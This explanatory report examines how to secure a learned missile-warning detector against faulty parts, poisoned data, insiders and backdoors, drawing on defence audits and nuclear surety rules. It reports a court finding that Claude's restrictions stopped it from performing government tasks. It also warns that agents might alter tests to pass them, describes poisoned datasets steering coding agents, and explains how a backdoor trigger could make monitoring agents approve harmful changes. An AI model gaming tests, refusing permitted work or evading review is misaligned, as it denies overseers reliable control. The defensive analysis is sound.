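GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) reports that none of the 16 parts GAO bought undercover on internet trading sites was legitimate. Sellers supplied four of them in response to orders for part numbers that GAO had made up. The sample was too small and selective to represent the whole market. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) concluded that the Defense Department could not fully ensure that its contractors' systems detected and avoided counterfeits.

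Ordinary defects are probably a more common source of bad data than counterfeits or sabotage. GAO's *Space and Missile Defense Acquisitions* (2011) examined 21 military and NASA programmes and found parts-quality problems in all of them. Electronic parts were involved in 64.7 per cent of the problems. The causes included poor workmanship, contamination and untested manufacturing processes. A control that catches only deliberate tampering would let bad data from these defects into the training set.

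The Defense Department's Inspector General later audited how well the military protected its most important systems from sabotage through suppliers. The first audit, *The Missile Defense Agency Can Improve Supply Chain Security* (2017), covered the system that defends the United States against long-range missiles. Roll Call's *Space Force Could Be Compromised From the Get-Go, Watchdog Warns* (2018) quotes the audit's finding that the agency "faces an increased risk that an adversary could infiltrate the supply chain".

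The second audit dealt with missile warning itself. The DoD Inspector General's *Air Force Space Command Supply Chain Risk Management of Strategic Capabilities* (2018) found that the Air Force had begun to manage supplier risk for its infrared warning satellites but had not fully followed department policy. Its list of critical components was incomplete and left out software and firmware. The Air Force had not always required accredited suppliers for custom chips and had not independently checked that contractors were following the rules.

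The auditors concluded that an adversary had an opportunity to interfere, but they did not report that one had. They examined only the Air Force's own processes, so contractors may have protected the parts better than the Air Force could demonstrate. The Air Force agreed with every recommendation and promised to finish the work by March 2020. Missing firmware lists would be a particular problem for a learned detector, because its developers need to know which firmware produced each recording.

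### Current US guidance on chips

The US National Security Agency's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), guidance for military programmes that use custom or programmable chips, defines three levels of assurance. A programme chooses a level based on how much harm the country would suffer if the whole system failed or an enemy subverted it, and how much the system depends on the chip. The highest level is for systems whose failure could cause "exceptionally grave harm" or threaten the existence of the US government, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *NSA Posts Cybersecurity Technical Report on DOD's Customizable Microelectronics*. A critical chip in a missile-warning sensor would presumably belong at this level.

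NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists best practices at all three levels for field-programmable gate arrays, chips that customers can configure after manufacture. For application-specific chips, whose function is fixed at the factory, it lists best practices only at the lowest level, published on 25 August 2026. A catalogue of threats to those chips came out on the same day. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, the catalogue covers 18 categories of compromise, including attacks through design software and through designs bought from other companies.

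The NSA says its series on programmable chips covers manufacture, purchase, programming and first attachment to a system. A satellite may run for many years after that, and its operators may change its firmware and calibration several times. Guidance on making a trustworthy chip also doesn't cover what a training team should do with recordings from a sensor later found to have been faulty.

### Controls before and after launch

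GAO notes that engineers usually cannot repair a military satellite once it is in orbit. This rules out some controls on parts, but controls on data still work.

| Control | New satellites and ground equipment | Satellites already in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted suppliers | Yes | No, because the parts are already installed |
| Physical inspection | Yes | No, though operators can test how the sensor behaves |
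| Signed firmware | Yes | For later updates, if the satellite can check signatures; if it can't, staff can check them before transmission |
| Calibration against independent references | Yes | Yes |
| Training records that name hardware and firmware versions | Yes | Yes; staff can partly reconstruct older entries from maintenance logs |

Buying from trusted suppliers would have prevented all seven incidents that O'Reilly described. In 2009 the agency required its contractors to buy from original manufacturers or their authorised distributors unless the part was no longer available. That exception matters for long-lived equipment such as ground radars, which may need spares that nobody makes any more. When the agency assessed 51 independent distributors, it rated 61 per cent as moderate or high risk.

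The agency's required inspections for parts from such distributors included X-rays, checks of the silicon inside the chip and chemical tests for false coatings. These catch many relabelled chips, but O'Reilly told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a used chip with the correct silicon can pass acceptance tests and fail later.

A firmware signature check can detect changes made after signing, but not malicious code added before signing, as happened with the SolarWinds updates. Operators should also sign calibration tables, since a changed table can shift every reading while the firmware stays the same.

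Calibration against an independent reference is the most direct remedy for the error in the worked example. Operators can observe a star whose infrared brightness other instruments have measured. If single measurements scatter by 10 per cent, the average of 100 has an uncertainty of about 1 per cent, so a 5 per cent error would be easy to detect. The check needs no missile launches, and retraining cannot hide the error because the check doesn't involve the detector. It could still miss a fault that appears only at the brightness of a real plume, or a hidden function that acts only on certain patterns. Comparison with another satellite that saw the same launch helps reveal the brightness-dependent fault, provided the two satellites do not share a calibration table.

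Once operators find an error, they need to know which recordings it affected. Each training example should be labeled with the sensor's identity, its hardware revision, and the versions of its firmware and calibration table. If the archive also keeps the raw readings, engineers can apply the correct table to them and retrain, although this cannot recover anything that a faulty sensor failed to record. Such reprocessing is possible in principle for the US infrared satellites, which the DoD Inspector General describes as sending raw data to the ground.

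These records also let testers hold back all the recordings from one sensor version and see how a model trained on the others performs on them. Real launches are too scarce for this test to show much on its own, since four sensor versions sharing a year's events equally would have only about 16 each. Testers can learn more from the same launches by raising and lowering the recorded brightness by a few per cent and checking how much the scores change. This shows how accurate the calibration has to be for the detector to remain reliable, though not whether a sensor is wrong.

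## Insiders, suppliers and software agents with authority to change the model

Inspections and signed firmware do little against someone whose job is to change the model. Analysts decide which recordings to keep, engineers decide how to train on them, and officials decide which version to install. An attacker who holds one of these jobs, or who bribes or deceives someone who does, can corrupt a warning detector without having to break into a system.

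### Powers that come with the job

| Power | Harmful use | Ordinary reason for the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Leave out launches of one type of missile | The recordings were noisy or came from a faulty sensor |
| Changing labels | Mark a few real launches as false tracks | The first analyst made a mistake |
| Setting training options | Give rare events less weight | Operators want fewer false alarms |
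| Selecting the released version | Pick the candidate that is weakest on one type of missile | It had a good overall score |
| Granting exceptions | Waive a failed test or a missing record | The old model is out of date and operators need the new one |

Any of these choices can be right, and competent engineers often disagree about them. For instance, an engineer might reduce the weight of one state's launches in training to defend against poisoning or to hide that state's missiles. A reviewer who sees only the setting can't tell which was the reason.

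Misuse of the authority to choose which version is released may be the hardest kind to prove, because the insider alters nothing. Training usually starts from random numbers, so engineers who train the same model 20 times get 20 slightly different detectors. Suppose all 20 pass the official test, but their miss rates on one type of missile follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the worst of the 20 would miss about 16 per cent of those missiles. To identify it, an insider would need to test the candidates privately against that missile, probably in simulation. They could then release it as an honestly trained model with honest test results. Engineers can prevent this by setting the selection rule before training starts and keeping a record of every candidate, including the rejected ones.

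Waivers are dangerous because a single one can cancel any other control. Drift also gives anyone requesting one a good argument, which gets stronger the longer approval takes.

### The two-person rule

The main US safeguard against a lone insider in nuclear work is the two-person rule, which the Air Force calls the two-person concept. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), it is meant to reduce and detect opportunities for a person acting alone to do something wrong to a nuclear weapon, a nuclear weapon system or a critical component.

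A team needs at least two people authorised by the commander. Each must be certified under a personnel reliability programme, know the task's safety and security requirements, have completed the relevant training and be assigned to the task. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", so a colleague who doesn't understand the work does not count as the second person.

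The Air Force also restricts who may form a two-person team. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and a guard at the entrance can't form one with somebody inside. People with access to Sigma 14 information, which concerns ways to set off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, can't join a team with access to weapons. An organisation that trains a warning detector could adopt a similar restriction. The staff who build backdoored models to test its scanners know what the scanners miss, so they should not also approve releases.

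Staff must report a violation if one person alone had the opportunity to tamper, even if nobody finds any damage. If the same rule applied to a model, staff would have to report an hour in which one engineer alone could have overwritten the approved weights, whether or not the file changed.

The rule can protect a component from production to destruction, or for only part of that time. The starting point matters a great deal for a learned detector, because if two-person control begins when the finished file arrives, one person may already have chosen the data, changed the labels and selected the version.

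The rule doesn't obviously apply to a warning detector, because a detector is not a weapon. But software can qualify as a critical component, and the National Security Agency may request that status for software it produces for use with nuclear weapons.

### Screening people and measuring the result

Under the Personnel Reliability Program, officials decide who is fit to hold designated positions in nuclear work, including some in nuclear command and control. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5210.42* (2015) includes a table for identifying these positions, and the U.S. Air Force supplements it with *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024). An engineer who retrains a warning detector would presumably be covered only if the department designated that job.

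According to ClearanceJobs (2025), a certifying official reviews the candidate's security investigation, personnel file and health records and then interviews the candidate. Everyone selected is subject to drug testing, and people in designated command-and-control positions are also subject to random polygraphs. After certification, the official and others must keep up "frequent and consistent" observation of the person's behaviour and performance.

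There is little good evidence of how well these controls work. The Defense Department's manual sets out a format for an annual status report on the programme, but even a full count of the people removed wouldn't show how many dangerous people the programme had missed. Sabotage is also rare enough that years without a known case are weak evidence that the controls would stop the next attempt.

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked for warheads, but nobody noticed the mistake for about a day and a half. Although this was not an attack, it shows that extra checks add little if each person assumes someone else has already looked.

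A small calculation shows why the reviewer's competence matters so much. Let $p$ be the probability that the person proposing a change is malicious, and assume the reviewer is malicious with the same probability, independently. Let $d$ be the probability that an honest reviewer detects a harmful change. The probability that a malicious person proposes a change and gets it through is

$$p\,[\,p + (1-p)(1-d)\,].$$

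If one person in 1,000 is malicious and nobody reviews the change, the probability that a harmful change gets through is 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who catches 10 per cent of harmful changes lowers it only to about 1 in 1,100, while one who catches 90 per cent lowers it to about 1 in 10,000. To get the same reduction from better screening alone, the programme would have to remove about nine in ten of the malicious people it now lets through.

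The one-in-a-million figure people might expect from two independent reviewers applies only if $d$ is 1, so that an attack requires two malicious people, and if one insider can't recruit the other.

### Two people for a label and two for a release

Suppose an analyst wants to change a track's label from "missile" to "false". Under a two-person rule, a second analyst would label the track from the raw recording without seeing the first analyst's answer or reasons. If the two disagreed, the track would stay out of training until someone settled the disagreement. The record would keep the old label and both analysts' opinions and names.

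A second labelling would take little time for tracks already labelled as missiles, since there are only about five a month. A real launch that an insider labels "false" from the start is harder to catch, because it sits among 6,500 other tracks. Relabelling all of them at two minutes each would take about 217 hours a month, more than one full-time job. If analysts instead relabelled a random tenth, they would have a 10 per cent chance of checking a single wrong label, a 34 per cent chance of checking at least one of four, and a 75 per cent chance of checking at least one of 13. A few wrong labels could therefore easily get through, and because real events are so scarce, a few may be enough to corrupt the model. For a warning detector, relabelling every track seems worth the cost of an extra analyst.

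For a model release, the second person should be an engineer who took no part in training. That engineer would repeat the tests on the stored file, compare the training data with the approved list, and confirm that the team had followed the selection rule. Neither person should be able to install the model alone. The Air Force already has a similar safeguard for stored critical components, which it can keep behind two locks that no one person can open.

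Waiving a test should require approval from a third person outside the team. The two people working on the release share a deadline, so they are poor judges of whether to waive a test that would delay the release.

### Malice in millions of weights

A serious objection to relying on a two-person rule is that the Air Force expects each team member to recognise an incorrect act, and nobody can recognise malice by reading millions of weights. A second engineer who approves a finished model after looking at its test scores might technically comply with the rule but would not detect a backdoor.

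Reviewers who can't judge a model by its contents can still check its inputs and the recorded steps. The Air Force's rule works this way for hardware. Two technicians handling a sealed guidance unit can't see the state of its circuits, but they can see whether one of them opens it. Likewise, two engineers can see that someone relabelled four tracks, changed a training option or replaced a file, provided that the system records these actions and no single person can edit the record. If the starting material is also controlled, they can use this record to judge the model by its history.

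I think the reply is right about tampering during the process, but the recorded steps look normal if a foreign state has carried out misleading launches or if a compiler is corrupt. An engineer with a plausible reason for each choice can also do harm without hiding any of those choices.

 Independent examiners who ask why a choice was necessary, and not only who made it, can help with that last problem.

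The Air Force also wants its teams to detect a wrong act early enough to stop it. A reviewer who reads a training log three weeks after release can only recommend withdrawing the model.

### Escorts who could not follow the work

In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud computing systems. Only US citizens with security clearances may access the department's most sensitive data, so Microsoft had cleared citizens, called digital escorts, supervise the engineers. The escorts often lacked the skill to do this. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience, and the engineers they supervised had far more advanced skills.

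The arrangement lasted nearly a decade, and ProPublica found that Pentagon officials under three presidents had not noticed it. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the practice to the government, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention China-based operations or foreign engineers.

ProPublica's reporting shows that the systems were exposed to sabotage and spying, not that either took place. The escorts' clearances lowered their own $p$ in the calculation above, but many escorts had a low $d$. The Air Force's rule for visitors is stricter on this point because it requires escorts to be capable of detecting incorrect acts. Someone who doesn't qualify for a two-person team may enter a restricted area only for a specific task and with a qualified team as escort.

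Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department work after the first reports of the practice. In September 2025 the department banned cloud vendors from using China-based personnel on its systems and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by their foreign engineers, according to ProPublica. The ban removes one group of people whom a hostile government could pressure. The record is more useful against insiders in general, but only if someone who understands the recorded commands reads it.

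A contractor that retrains a warning detector could create the same problem even if all its staff were American. If the government's representative can't follow the training code, the contractor's engineers are effectively unsupervised.

### Is a supplier's power over its model a security risk?

Two US courts have considered this question in disputes between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. On 3 March, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Claude a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

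The government's case rested partly on what Anthropic could do to Claude. In a memorandum, the department cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". It also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, and took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. S&P Global reported that at a hearing in March, a government lawyer argued that Anthropic might manipulate future updates to interfere with military operations.

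Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company can't change Claude's functions or cut off access once Claude is running on government systems. The government's lawyer did not dispute this and conceded there was no evidence that Anthropic could update the model there without the department's consent, though an audit was under way. Anthropic also argued that the department had less drastic options, such as not buying Claude if it didn't meet the department's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

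The designation relied on two laws with different definitions of risk, so the case went to two courts.

| | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Legal definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product so as to deny or disrupt its function |
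| View of the supplier's power | Anthropic had no backdoor access to deployed models | Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), one of her reasons was that the Pentagon had continued to pursue work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin also found Anthropic's technology no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, according to MeriTalk.

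The D.C. Circuit majority took a broader view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that motive was irrelevant under this law. It answered the point about remote access by saying that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" and needs new versions, which Anthropic trains.

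Judge Karen Henderson dissented. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that Henderson read the law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive acts of subversion. On that reading, a contractor that openly enforces the terms of its contract is not a supply-chain risk.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so the two outcomes are compatible. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal the California ruling.

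The courts disagreed more about law than about engineering. A customer that holds its own copy of a model and controls installation can prevent the supplier from changing that copy, but still depends on the supplier for the next version. Operators of a warning detector can refuse updates only until drift makes the current model too inaccurate, and a new generation of sensors could make that happen abruptly.

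Henderson's distinction between open and hidden restrictions also matters technically. Testers can measure a disclosed restriction, and operators can plan around it or choose another product, but they may never find a backdoor. The majority's approach is still safer for access control, because engineers can establish what a supplier is able to change more reliably than its motives.

If the operators of a warning detector had to exclude their only supplier within 180 days, they would also need someone else who could retrain the model. A contract could provide for this by giving the government the training data, code and records, and by paying a second team to practise using them.

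### AI agents as holders of authority

AI agents, which can write and run code by themselves, could prepare data for a warning detector, write parts of the update pipeline or start training runs. Each job would give an agent some of the powers in the table of insider powers, so an agent with the necessary permissions is effectively an insider. An attacker may also be able to control the agent through what it reads. In the Microsoft study, poisoned datasets and model checkpoints made coding agents run an attacker's software.

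According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, aims to ensure that no vendor can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. This principle fits both the detector and any software agent that works on its update pipeline. If the agent runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier could change its behaviour without the knowledge of the people who approved the old version. Running a fixed version on government computers would prevent this.

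The memorandum's principle doesn't settle whether an agent can count as one of the two people, but the Air Force's requirements suggest that it can't. An agent has no personnel file, and a certifying official can't usefully interview it or hold it responsible for breaking an order. It is more like an escorted visitor, who may do a specific task while a qualified team watches.

Escorting an agent is difficult for the same reason that escorting Microsoft's engineers was. An agent may write code faster than its supervisors can read it. If it makes 1,000 changes a day and a careful review takes two minutes, one person working eight hours can review 240 of them. That reviewer would have to let the other 760 through unread or slow the agent down. A practical compromise is to let agents work freely on copies that can't reach the operational system, and require two people to approve any change to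 the approved data, the labels, the training options, the tests or the released model.

The separation of duties should also apply between agents. An agent that writes training code should not be able to edit the tests, because changing a test may be the easiest way to pass it. No agent should be able to grant itself permissions, approve an exception or delete its own logs. Each agent needs its own account, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of the engineer who started it.

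An agent could still be useful as an extra reviewer. It could relabel all 6,500 tracks every month and pass any disagreements to an analyst, which would reduce the work of double labelling. But a second agent adds less protection if it runs on the same model as the first. Suppose each agent overlooks 10 per cent of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook only 1 per cent of those changes. If half of each agent's mistakes come from a shared weakness, that figure rises to a little over 5 per cent. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in the shared model, a single trigger could make both agents approve a harmful change.

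Using agents from different developers reduces the overlap, although models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. Agents are in one respect easier to supervise than people. Engineers can record every command an agent runs, and before giving it any authority they can estimate its $d$ by testing it on thousands of planted errors, which is more testing than most organisations could give a human reviewer.

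## Nuclear surety rules applied to a learned model

US nuclear forces already use outside examiners who search software for deliberate sabotage. Their work is part of nuclear surety, the programme of safety, security and control measures against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Air Force wrote its surety rules for weapons and human-readable program code. Many of the rules would still work for a learned warning detector, even though it is not a weapon and nobody can read its weights.

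### What the rules cover

Four Defense Department standards underlie the rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual also known as DAFMAN 91-119, lists them. The military must have "positive measures" to:

1. keep a weapon in an accident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield
2. prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except under emergency war orders or when competent authority directs it
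3. prevent the same actions from happening inadvertently
4. keep nuclear weapons secure.

A false alarm could lead to nuclear war without breaking any of these standards. If a president believed a corrupted detector's false warning of an attack and ordered a launch, the launch would be deliberate and directed by competent authority.

The manual applies to software that handles data to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. Its central concept is the critical signal, a command or data transfer that readies a weapon for use or makes it safe. Such a signal starts when an authorised person acts and ends with an effect on the weapon, such as the ignition of a rocket motor. Warning comes earlier, because it informs the people who decide whether to act, so a detector that does only this appears to fall outside the manual. That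 would change if designers made an alert one of the conditions that launch software checks before passing on a command.

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, last amended in March 2026) allows units to use only certified items in nuclear operations. But it defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon, the means of delivering it and the associated support, without mentioning warning. The department's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) has a similar definition. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) requires certification of software that "commands, controls, targets, or retargets" land-based missiles.

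The best argument for including missile warning is that it belongs to nuclear command and control. In a policy directive on the nuclear mission, the U.S. Air Force (2017) listed command-and-control systems among its weapon systems, but the same sentence put missile warning among the support forces, alongside tankers and airlift. The service reissued the directive in 2018 and may have changed the wording. Outsiders can't settle the question by checking the master list of certified items for warning software, because only users on government networks can see it.

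Missile warning has its own controls. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom-of-information law. The instruction gives one office strict control over the warning architecture through review boards and configuration control boards. It may since have been replaced, but Hayes thinks its main principles still apply. Strategic Command also tests nuclear command and control and quantifies its reliability, according to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. These boards and tests can prevent many mistakes, but a backdoor could pass both unless somebody looks for it.

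If the Air Force extended the manual to missile warning, the manual's existing definition of software would cover a model's weights. The definition includes external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect what a weapon system does, and weights are data that determine a model's answers. The alarm threshold would count for the same reason, and a sensor's calibration table probably would too. A contractor could not avoid review by arguing that it had changed only data. The manual also applies to the Space Force, which runs the warning satellites, until that service publishes its own rules.

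### How examiners look for sabotage

The Air Force uses three kinds of safety verification for software. In regression testing, the lightest kind, the developer reruns tests to confirm that a change elsewhere has not affected critical signals. In a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation, an independent organisation examines the software but assumes that any defects are honest mistakes. A Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) drops that assumption. The Department of the Air Force describes it in enough detail to reconstruct the main steps:

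1. The programme office chooses examiners who are independent of the developer in management, funding and technical work. The two groups can't belong to the same company. If both are in government, they can't share a superior below the head of a major command or agency. The developer can't hire former examiners for the same programme for at least three years, or for one release cycle if that is longer.
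2. The examiners write their own requirements and tests, which must actively look for sabotage and unintended actions.
3. They keep their methods from the developer. Even their defect reports should not reveal which test found the problem.
4. They assemble their own copy of the development tools. The developer supplies only what they need to duplicate its set-up, and they get everything else from the original providers.
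5. They test the final software on the same kind of hardware that the weapon system uses, or on a simulation that is demonstrably equivalent, with data that represent real operations.
6. They rebuild the software from its source code and compare the result with the delivered version, bit for bit.
7. They send any defect that looks like sabotage directly to the Air Force Safety Center.

The examiners must also protect their own work from sabotage, in part by keeping records that nobody can later disown. In the missile force, an independent contractor does the analysis while the developer is still writing the software. After the bit-for-bit comparison, the government keeps the software under two-person control until the software is decertified or destroyed, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

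Each step blocks a different kind of attack. Keeping the tests secret prevents an insider from tuning a corrupt program to pass them. Getting tools from their original providers protects the examiners if someone has tampered with the developer's copies. Rebuilding from source would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, which corrupted the build but not the stored source code. Direct reporting keeps a programme manager with a deadline from deciding whether a suspicious defect matters.

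Most of the procedure would work on a learned detector, but secret tests would require withholding real launches from training, and these are scarce. If examiners withheld a fifth of each year's roughly 65 real events, they would have 13 a year to test with. A detector that caught all 13 could still have a true miss rate as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it caught every event withheld over ten years, that figure would fall to about 2.3 per cent, but the developer would have had a fifth less data to train on throughout. Examiners could withhold fewer real events by making their own simulated launches, provided they did not use the developer's simulator.

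The bit-for-bit comparison would work on the compiled detector if the examiners compiled the same weights with the same tools. Extending it to the weights would require training that gives identical results when repeated.

### The rules one by one

The table gives a verdict on eight of the manual's rules for nuclear-critical software, meaning software that can affect a critical signal.

| Rule | Verdict for a learned detector | Main reason |
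|---|---|---|
| Examiners must be able to read and audit all source code | Fails for the weights, works for the code around them | Nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do |
| Software must not be able to modify its own instructions | Transfers unchanged | A detector can run with fixed weights between releases |
| Units may field only certified configurations | Transfers unchanged | Installers can compare model files bit for bit |
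| Developers must protect software in transit | Transfers unchanged | Encryption and signatures work on any file |
| Developers must buy compilers without revealing their purpose | Transfers with adaptation | Training and conversion tools need the same protection |
| Nobody may use continuous delivery for nuclear-critical software | Transfers with adaptation | A full examination of every retrained model could leave operators with an outdated one |
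| Nuclear-critical software must not take input from continuously delivered software | Fails as written | The detector needs data from sensor software that may change often |
| Software must revert to a safe state after tampering | Fails | A silent detector may miss an attack |

The ban on self-modifying code would rule out a detector that keeps learning in service, like the industrial monitors that Kravchik and Shabtai studied. The ban mentions only instructions, so someone could argue that it doesn't cover learning, which changes only data. But a separate rule requires memory protection that makes constants read-only, so if engineers stored the weights as constants, the running program could not alter them. The Air Force also prohibits just-in-time compilation, in which a computer compiles parts of a program as it runs, because the result can vary from one run to the next. Some machine-learning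 software compiles this way by default, so engineers would have to compile the detector fully before delivery.

It is difficult to decide what belongs to a certified configuration. The Air Force certifies only complete releases, so changing the detector's threshold would create a new configuration even if every weight stayed the same. Calibration tables are harder, because satellites may need recalibration more often than anyone could certify a release. The examiners could instead certify the detector for a stated range of calibration values and test it at both ends of the range.

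The transport rules are easy to adopt. When developers put critical software on write-once discs, they must use a fresh disc, record everything in one session and close the disc to further changes. They must then compare the copy with the original using a different program from the one that wrote the disc, so that one corrupt program can't both alter a file and report it as intact. The training archive would need similar protection whenever someone moves it between sites, because an altered training label can do as much damage as an altered model weight.

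Covert purchases, which the manual calls "blind buys", prevent a supplier from tampering with the one copy of a compiler that will go into a nuclear system. For a learned detector, developers would need to buy training libraries, compression tools and any existing model they start from covertly too. This would be harder for missile-plume simulations, because the seller can probably guess what a customer wants them for. Covert purchase also doesn't protect against a flaw that reaches every customer, such as the backdoor in XZ Utils, and it would not have stopped the attack by Chen, Peng and colleagues, which worked with unmodified compilers.

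Continuous delivery automates the steps between a developer's change and the operational system so that updates can arrive often. The Department of the Air Force bans continuous delivery for nuclear-critical software because the method relies on the developer's own tests, while nuclear certification requires independent ones. Other software on a weapon system may use it if the design isolates the nuclear-critical part. Space Operations Command, by contrast, has presented continuous delivery as an advantage of its FORGE ground system.

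Isolated critical software can send status data to continuously delivered software but can't take input from it. If the Air Force classed a detector as nuclear-critical, this rule would cut it off from any sensor-processing software that receives continuous updates. Engineers would have to certify that software too, or let the detector accept data only in a fixed format that it checks before use. These checks would reject malformed data but not a correctly formatted track with the wrong brightness.

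The same rule is useful if the manual does not cover the detector. Weapon software could not take input from a detector that received continuous updates, so a person would have to relay information between the two. The Air Force presumably did not write the rule with AI in mind, but it supports, at the engineering level, the legal principle that humans decide on nuclear use.

### Weights that nobody can audit

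In an NSCCA, the examiners must evaluate software at the source-code level. They may use design documents and models as evidence, but not as the only basis for their judgement. The manual does not exempt automatically generated source code, which should be intelligible and easy to audit.

The Air Force's preferred check for hidden functions would be little help with a learned model. Testers show that a program contains no unused code by measuring whether their tests have run every statement in it. In an ordinary neural network, a single input passes through every layer, so one test could run every line of code while revealing almost nothing about how the network treats other inputs.

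Examiners could instead treat the training data and training code, which people can read, as the source, and the weights as the compiled result. At two minutes a track, one person would need about 14 years to check a ten-year archive of the Space Force's tracks, but a team could do that once and then check only new data. However, misleading launches by a foreign state would pass this check, so even a thorough audit of the model's origins would not establish what the model does.

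Using a simpler model would satisfy the rule more directly. Suppose a false-track filter uses 40 features of each track. A model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant has 41 numbers, and an examiner could question each one. If a hotter plume lowered the missile score, the developer would have to explain why. A small neural network with the same 40 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons has 14,301 numbers, and each feature affects the score through thousands of paths. The simpler model may be less accurate, but public accounts don't give enough information to estimate by how much.

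The missile force has a precedent for trusting data from an uncertified program. Air Force Global Strike Command describes an uncertified program called MERGER, which produces databases for missile launch facilities, and a certified program called QUICK, which then checks the data. The examiners don't need to trust MERGER as long as QUICK can detect a bad database.

A certified checker for a learned detector would need a definition of a bad model, and nobody can write a complete one. Examiners could still define some errors that must never occur, such as failing to report a track above a certain brightness and acceleration. For a small network, a program can sometimes prove that no input in such a range gets the wrong answer. The proof would rule out every trigger that might hide those tracks by changing other features, including triggers the examiners never imagined. It would not cover fainter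 tracks, or tampering with the sensor before the features reach the model.

### No safe state for a detector

Nuclear-critical software must revert to a known safe state if it detects an unauthorised change to its running code. For a weapon, a safe state is one in which the final step of launch or release can't cause a nuclear detonation. The Department of the Air Force treats a command that fails to reach a weapon as a reliability problem and generally not a safety problem, so a missile that fails to launch generally counts as safe.

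A detector has no equivalent safe state, because a missed attack and a false alarm can both be dangerous. Its operators would have to choose among imperfect responses to tampering.

| Response | Effect on missed attacks | Effect on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the detector down | It misses every attack | It raises none |
| Keep it running and mark it as suspect | It may miss attacks that the tampering hides | It may raise alarms that the tampering causes |
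| Bypass it and show operators every track | Operators can still see every launch that the sensors detected | Operators must sort far more false tracks |
| Restore an earlier version | It may miss newer missiles | It may misread newer kinds of clutter |

Shutting down a corrupted detector can't reduce the number of attacks it misses, because a detector that is off misses all of them. Shutting it down does prevent false alarms, and it keeps people from taking the lack of an alarm as a sign that there is no attack. If a detector's main weakness is missed attacks and operators have no replacement, they may do better to keep it running with a clear warning.

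Bypassing the detector comes closest to a safe state, but it works only for software that filters tracks. Space Force personnel handled every track before the filter existed and could do so again if they stayed in practice. More sensitive satellites will produce more false tracks, which will make the filter more useful but may leave too many tracks for personnel to handle without it. If the learned software instead finds the tracks in the raw images, operators can fall back only on a different detector.

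Whatever the response, operators need to know that the detector has stopped working. The manual suggests a design for weapons in which a small separate device monitors a regular "keep alive" message and deactivates all critical functions if the messages stop. A warning system could use a similar device to tell officers that the detector was out of service. Otherwise, they could mistake a failed detector's quiet screen for an absence of missiles. Officers would still have to interpret the outage, since an enemy planning a first strike would have good reason to disable warning beforehand.

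An attacker who can't hide a backdoor might also exploit an automatic shutdown by tampering with the detector openly, at a time of their choosing, so that it turns itself off. The missile force can absorb this kind of disruption. A unit that finds the wrong software in a launch control centre can transfer responsibility to another centre during the investigation, and if the software is in a launch facility, the unit can take that missile off alert. A warning system could also transfer work to a second site, but this would help only if that site did not run the same corrupt release.

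### What the navigation rules suggest about combining sensors

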